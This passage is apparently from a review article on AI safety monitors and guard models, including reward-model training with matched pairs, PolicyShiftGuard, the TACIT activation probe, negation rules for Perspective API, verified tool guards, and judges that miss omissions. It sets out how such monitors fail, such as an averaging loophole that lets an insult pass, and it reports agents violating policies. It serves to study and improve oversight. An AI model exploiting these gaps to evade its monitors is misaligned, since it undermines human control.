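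For the first kind, a language model (Gemini 2.0 Flash) lists the qualities that should matter for a question, such as factual accuracy. It then creates approximately minimal pairs by rewriting an answer to be better or worse in one quality while changing as little else as possible. The reward model learns to score the better version higher.

The second kind pairs two answers with an unrelated question and labels them a tie. Both are now equally useless, so differences in length or style shouldn't affect their scores. This also discourages the model from ignoring the question, because the same two answers should score differently under their original question and equally under the unrelated one.

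With Δ as the difference in reward between the two answers, the loss is:

−Σ log σ(Δ) − (λ/2) Σ [log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)]

The first sum runs over pairs in which one answer is better, and it shrinks as the model scores that answer further above the other. The second runs over tied pairs and is smallest when Δ = 0. The formula printed in the paper has an extra minus sign, which would reward the model for scoring tied answers differently. The researchers set λ to 1.

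They compared Crome with an ordinary reward model and with RRM, an earlier method that also adds training pairs. For a model based on Gemma-2-9B that compares two answers directly, the accuracies on RewardBench were:

| Category | Ordinary | RRM | Crome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 97.9 | 97.1 | 97.5 |
| Chat Hard | 63.6 | 71.1 | 72.3 |
| Safety | 77.5 | 74.7 | 87.1 |
| Reasoning | 85.9 | 87.3 | 94.4 |
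| Average | 81.2 | 82.5 | 87.8 |

Crome's gains in Safety and Reasoning are large and recur across three base models and two types of reward model. The losses are small. Its Chat accuracy was lower than the ordinary model's in all six combinations, by at most 1.5 points, and it did worse than RRM on Chat Hard in three of them.

Crome also reduced oversensitivity to edits it had never trained on. On reWordBench, the Gemma-2-9B version outperformed the competing models on 21 of 23 kinds of edit. There is no equivalent test for excessive invariance. The two answers in a RewardBench pair can differ in many ways, so a higher score there doesn't show that the model can detect a single error, such as a wrong dose. One could train Crome without any pairs about, say, factual accuracy and then test it on factual errors, but Srivastava and colleagues don't report such an experiment.

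They report that every version trained with some kind of neutral pair beat the version trained only on better and worse answers. They preferred to make neutral pairs from unrelated questions rather than paraphrases because a paraphrase can accidentally change the content, a fault also found in the paraphrases used to train guard models.

The main extra work is preparing the data, since a language model has to write and check the pairs. That model doesn't need to be especially strong. When the open-weight Gemma-3-27B did this, the average was still 85.2, compared with 80.6 for the ordinary model.

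### Training a guard to follow a changed policy

PolicyShiftGuard, the image guard that Song and colleagues built, is the best test so far of whether training on pairs helps with unfamiliar rules. Its training has two stages. In the first, the guard learns from images with written policies whose order and names keep changing, so that it can't rely on a rule's position. The second stage uses matched pairs, in which one policy forbids an image and another permits it. A special term in the loss compares the two:

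max(0, m − [s(block | forbidding policy) − s(block | permitting policy)])

Here s is the guard's score for blocking. The term is zero once the forbidding policy raises that score by at least m.

The researchers kept 12 policies out of training. The table gives accuracy and, under "pairs", the Policy Shift Score.

| Model | Familiar policies: accuracy | Familiar policies: pairs | Held-out policies: accuracy | Held-out policies: pairs |
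|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, untrained | 54.5 | 9.5 | 50.7 | 0.0 |
| 7B guard, first stage | 88.3 | 83.1 | 67.2 | 57.5 |
| 7B guard, both stages | 86.3 | 73.8 | 69.9 | 70.4 |
| 3B guard, first stage | 86.1 | 76.2 | 60.7 | 52.2 |
| 3B guard, both stages | 86.6 | 79.0 | 61.1 | 50.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70.1 | 45.4 | 78.3 | 55.9 |

Most of the improvement came from the first stage. For the larger guard, the matched pairs then added 13 points on held-out policies but subtracted 9 on familiar ones. For the smaller guard, they did not help on held-out policies. Even the larger guard's accuracy dropped from 86% on familiar policies to 70% on held-out ones, below Gemini 3 Flash's 78%. However, the guard took only 0.16 seconds per image, compared with about 6 for Gemini.

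The comparison between the two policies seems essential. When Song and colleagues trained the larger guard on the second-stage data without the pair term, its average F1 fell from 72.9 after the first stage to 59.2. With the term, it rose to 76.9.

The held-out policies are only partly new, because they cover the same seven categories of risk in the same structured style as the training policies. The study doesn't measure how often rewording a rule changes the guard's verdict, so any increase in oversensitivity is unknown.

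Training on matched pairs can teach a model another shortcut. *Governed Deduction* (2026) used matched cases in which the same material needed opposite verdicts depending on one other input. A trained model was right 99.19% of the time, but a control showed that the other input alone was enough to predict the answer. Without that clue, accuracy fell to 50%, although the policy still determined every answer. An auditor who tested only on the original pairs would have concluded that the problem was solved.

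### A loss that penalizes unused information

All of these methods need someone to choose the edits. Jacobsen and colleagues proposed a loss that doesn't. It builds on their reversible network, which splits a picture into class scores z_s and a remainder z_n that plays no part in the verdict. They add a second classifier that tries to predict the label from z_n, and train the network to make it fail:

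min over the network, max over the second classifier: −log p_s(y) + log p_n(y)

p_s(y) is the probability that the scores assign to the right label, and p_n(y) is the probability that the second classifier assigns to it. Ordinary training uses only the first term. The second term pushes any remaining information about the label out of z_n, and because the network is reversible, that information has to go into z_s. A monitor that had learned only the verb "wipe" would still be penalized as long as the order of copying and deleting could be recovered from z_n.

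Their theorem concerns what happens when someone edits the inputs after training. It assumes that:

- training has succeeded completely, so that I(y; z_n) = 0;
- the edits don't make z_n more informative about the label;
- on the edited inputs, I(y; z_s | z_n) ≤ I(y; z_s), meaning that z_s and z_n hold no information that appears only when the two are combined.

The scores for edited inputs then contain as much information about the label as the original inputs did. (The edited inputs must also still determine the label as fully as before, because no network can recover a label that the edit has made unknowable.)

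The third assumption is a serious restriction for monitors. In the crossed tests of financial rules, only the combination of rule and scenario predicted the verdict. If one of them were in z_s and the other in z_n, the guarantee wouldn't apply. Information in the scores also doesn't guarantee a right verdict, since the scores might contain the answer in a form that the final step decodes incorrectly.

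In practice the loss helped but left many errors. The network trained on digits with a planted clue and was then tested without it. When the clue was a single pixel, the error rate was 57.1% after ordinary training and 34.7% with the new loss. When the clue was a background texture, the rates were 73.7% and 60.0%. The paper's headline improvement of 38 points comes from a comparison with a different network, a ResNet. With the same network, the improvement is 22 points.

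The method requires a reversible network and trains two classifiers against each other. This training can be unstable, so the researchers added a third term to the training objective to stabilize it. Rauter and colleagues point out that the paper doesn't report robustness to ordinary attacks, so the effect on oversensitivity is unknown. Unfortunately, text monitors trained this way are hard to find, although this is the only remedy here that can be designed without guessing which details will matter.

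### Reading a model's internal states

Jiao and Anderson built a detector called TACIT based on their finding that, for matched tool-use pairs, activations contain a distinction missing from the guards' answers. A language model reads the log of an agent's work once, without generating any text. A small classifier then uses the model's activations to estimate the probability that the log is unsafe. The simplest version trains this classifier by logistic regression, and the best version combines activations from several layers. Because TACIT uses its own model's activations rather than the agent's, it can monitor an agent whose internals are inaccessible.

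Across six benchmarks, the best version on Qwen3-4B reached a mean macro-F1 of 86.2. The strongest existing guard, AgentDoG-4B, scored 62.3. But TACIT had trained on other logs from the same six benchmarks. When the researchers held each benchmark out of training entirely, the lead shrank to 65.7 against 61.1:

| Benchmark | AgentDoG-4B | TACIT, benchmark held out | TACIT, benchmark in training |
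|---|---|---|---|
| R-Judge | 91.7 | 89.4 | 97.0 |
| ASSEBench | 79.4 | 84.3 | 89.8 |
| ATBench | 61.3 | 58.7 | 94.5 |
| OpenAgentSafety | 49.3 | 57.3 | 72.7 |
| AgentDojo | 41.5 | 56.2 | 76.9 |
| TraceSafe | 43.3 | 48.3 | 86.5 |

The last column uses a smaller set of test logs than the other two. The TraceSafe row is the most informative, because the matched pairs with damaged tool descriptions came from that benchmark. A readout trained on such cases recognizes them very well, but one that wasn't does about as well as guessing. On Llama-3.1-8B, the simplest version of TACIT scored 58.3 when benchmarks were held out, which was below AgentDoG.

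Sadhu and colleagues found the same pattern with their own probe. Its mean AUROC over 11 datasets was 0.849 when it had examples from the dataset being tested and 0.728 when it didn't. A model based only on word weights also scored 0.728. When they withheld all the safety datasets or all the regulatory ones, the probe did no better than chance on the withheld group. The threshold transferred even less well than the probe, and the false-alarm rate could reach 77% to 94% at a threshold carried over from other datasets.

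TACIT is quick to train and run. Its simplest version has 5,121 trainable parameters and trained in 0.36 hours, compared with 2.11 hours for fine-tuning the whole model. A verdict took 40 milliseconds, compared with 53 for AgentDoG and 215 for Qwen3Guard. A developer could retrain it for each new kind of edit, but only after someone had noticed that kind. Macro-F1 combines missed dangers with false alarms, and it doesn't measure how often TACIT's verdict changes when a single detail changes.

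### Writing the rule down

If a filter ignores "not", a programmer can handle "not" separately. Alexiou and Mertoguno did this for Perspective API. Their program finds the words that each "not" affects and splits the comment into negated and ordinary segments, which Perspective scores one by one. If a negated segment's score t is above 0.5, the program replaces it with 1 − t. The final score is the average of the segment scores, weighted by word count. This method lowered the score of the comment ending "you are not an idiot" from 0.80 to 0.11.

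The share of negated comments that the system scored as non-toxic rose from 0.3% to 82% on one set and 87% on the other. Replacing the negated insults with antonyms raised the share to only 37% to 42%, partly because many swearwords have no antonym. This method was also slow, because the program tries up to five antonyms for each negated word, so n words can produce 5ⁿ sentences.

These results are little evidence of how often the rule lets harmful comments through. Every comment in the tests was negated and counted as harmless, so a program that approved everything would have scored 100%. Averaging by length also creates an obvious loophole. If a four-word insult scores 0.95 and someone adds a harmless twelve-word clause containing "not", which scores 0.05, the average is (4 × 0.95 + 12 × 0.05)/16 = 0.275, and the insult passes. The rule also doesn't help with quotations, since someone who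 quotes a slur to condemn it may never write "not".

Exact rules suit agents better, because a program can often look up the facts that decide the verdict. *Auto-Policy, not Auto-Skill* (2026) tested six language models as separate checkers of unlock requests, which a policy allowed only under seven conditions. Two models let through more than 40% of the unauthorized requests, and a third, Gemma 31B, rejected 40% of the legitimate ones. The models tended to accept values that nearly matched a condition, which is a clear case of excessive invariance. A program that compared the values exactly made neither kind of error. It presumably applied the same conditions that defined the right answers, so its perfect score shows what exact checking can do once someone has written the policy correctly.

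In messier work, rules prevent agents from completing some legitimate tasks. *LEANGUARD* (2026) placed formally verified rules between agents and their tools on τ²-bench, a benchmark with tasks such as changing airline bookings. An LLM judge found policy violations in 5.6% of episodes, down from 9.7%, but agents completed 68.9% of tasks, down from 72.7%. Giving the agents feedback from the guard recovered about half of the lost tasks but raised the violation rate to 6.5%. Many of the faulty calls were in the wrong order, mostly because an agent acted before authenticating the customer or reading the relevant record, which is the same sort of mistake as in the backup example.

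Omissions leave nothing in the text for a rule or a judge to find. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) tested whether judges scored AI-written clinical notes lower when facts had been removed or false ones inserted. Eight judge designs scored the flawed note below the correct version for 79% to 94% of the insertions but only 50% to 63% of the omissions. Five types of remedy failed. It helped to turn the question of whether anything was missing into checks that particular items were present. One method caught 24.6% of omissions with a false-alarm rate of 2.7%, and another caught 36.9% with a rate of 6.2%, so both still missed most omissions. These figures may overstate how well the methods work, because the researchers settled the rules for both after seeing results.

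### Reasoning before the verdict

Letting a model think step by step is the simplest remedy to try, since it may need no new training. Li and colleagues found that it made Qwen3-4B noticeably better at changing its verdict when a violated rule was removed from the policy. It also made the model less likely to change its verdict when the rules were only shuffled. Verdicts then stayed consistent 89.1% of the time with thinking and 79.6% without. The effect was larger in *Auto-Policy, not Auto-Skill*. With reasoning switched on, the Gemma 31B checker that had rejected 40% of legitimate requests rejected none, and it let through only 2.5% of unauthorized ones.

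Longer reasoning helps most when rules interact. Zhang and colleagues compared GPT-5.5 at low and very high reasoning effort on *SafePyramid*. The extra effort made little difference when each rule could be applied separately. It added 5.5 points when some rules modified others, and 14.5 when the policy also used invented terms. Similarly, Llama-3.1-8B succeeded on the crossed financial rules once it could reason first.

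Reasoning first does not always help. In the coding study by Ismailov and Asanova, models that reasoned first were no better at responding to a changed word. Song and colleagues trained versions of PolicyShiftGuard to reason before answering, and the larger one had an average F1 of 64.6, compared with 76.9 for the version that answered at once. GuardReasoner-3B, which also reasons, was the least consistent of the four models in Li and colleagues' shuffling test. Perhaps reasoning helps a model combine a rule with the facts once it has registered both, but only elaborates the mistake if the model has already taken the problem for a familiar one. Nobody has tested this directly.

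On PolicyShiftBench, thinking increased Qwen3.5-35B-A3B's time per image from 0.12 to 13.1 seconds. That delay may be acceptable for reviewing a few risky actions, but hardly for checking every message on a large service.

LPG-4B used its ten unwritten steps to try to keep the benefit of reasoning without the delay. It ran about 11 times as fast as Qwen3-4B with thinking and averaged 84.5% accuracy on Li and colleagues' benchmarks. But it hardly ever changed its verdict when Sadhu and colleagues reversed a rule, so the compression seems to have preserved accuracy without preserving sensitivity to what the rule allowed. The training data may partly explain this. Each unsafe conversation came with a list that included the rule it broke, and Li and colleagues describe no examples in which the same conversation was repeated without that rule and labelled "safe". Matched pairs of that kind would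 be a natural addition.

Reasoning cannot supply a fact that the monitor never receives. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) tested agents, not monitors, on tasks where nothing the model could read contained the deciding information. Each model broke the policy in 54 to 59 of the 60 risky cases. A monitor in that position needs the missing record, just as the judges that Kumar and colleagues tested needed the source document.
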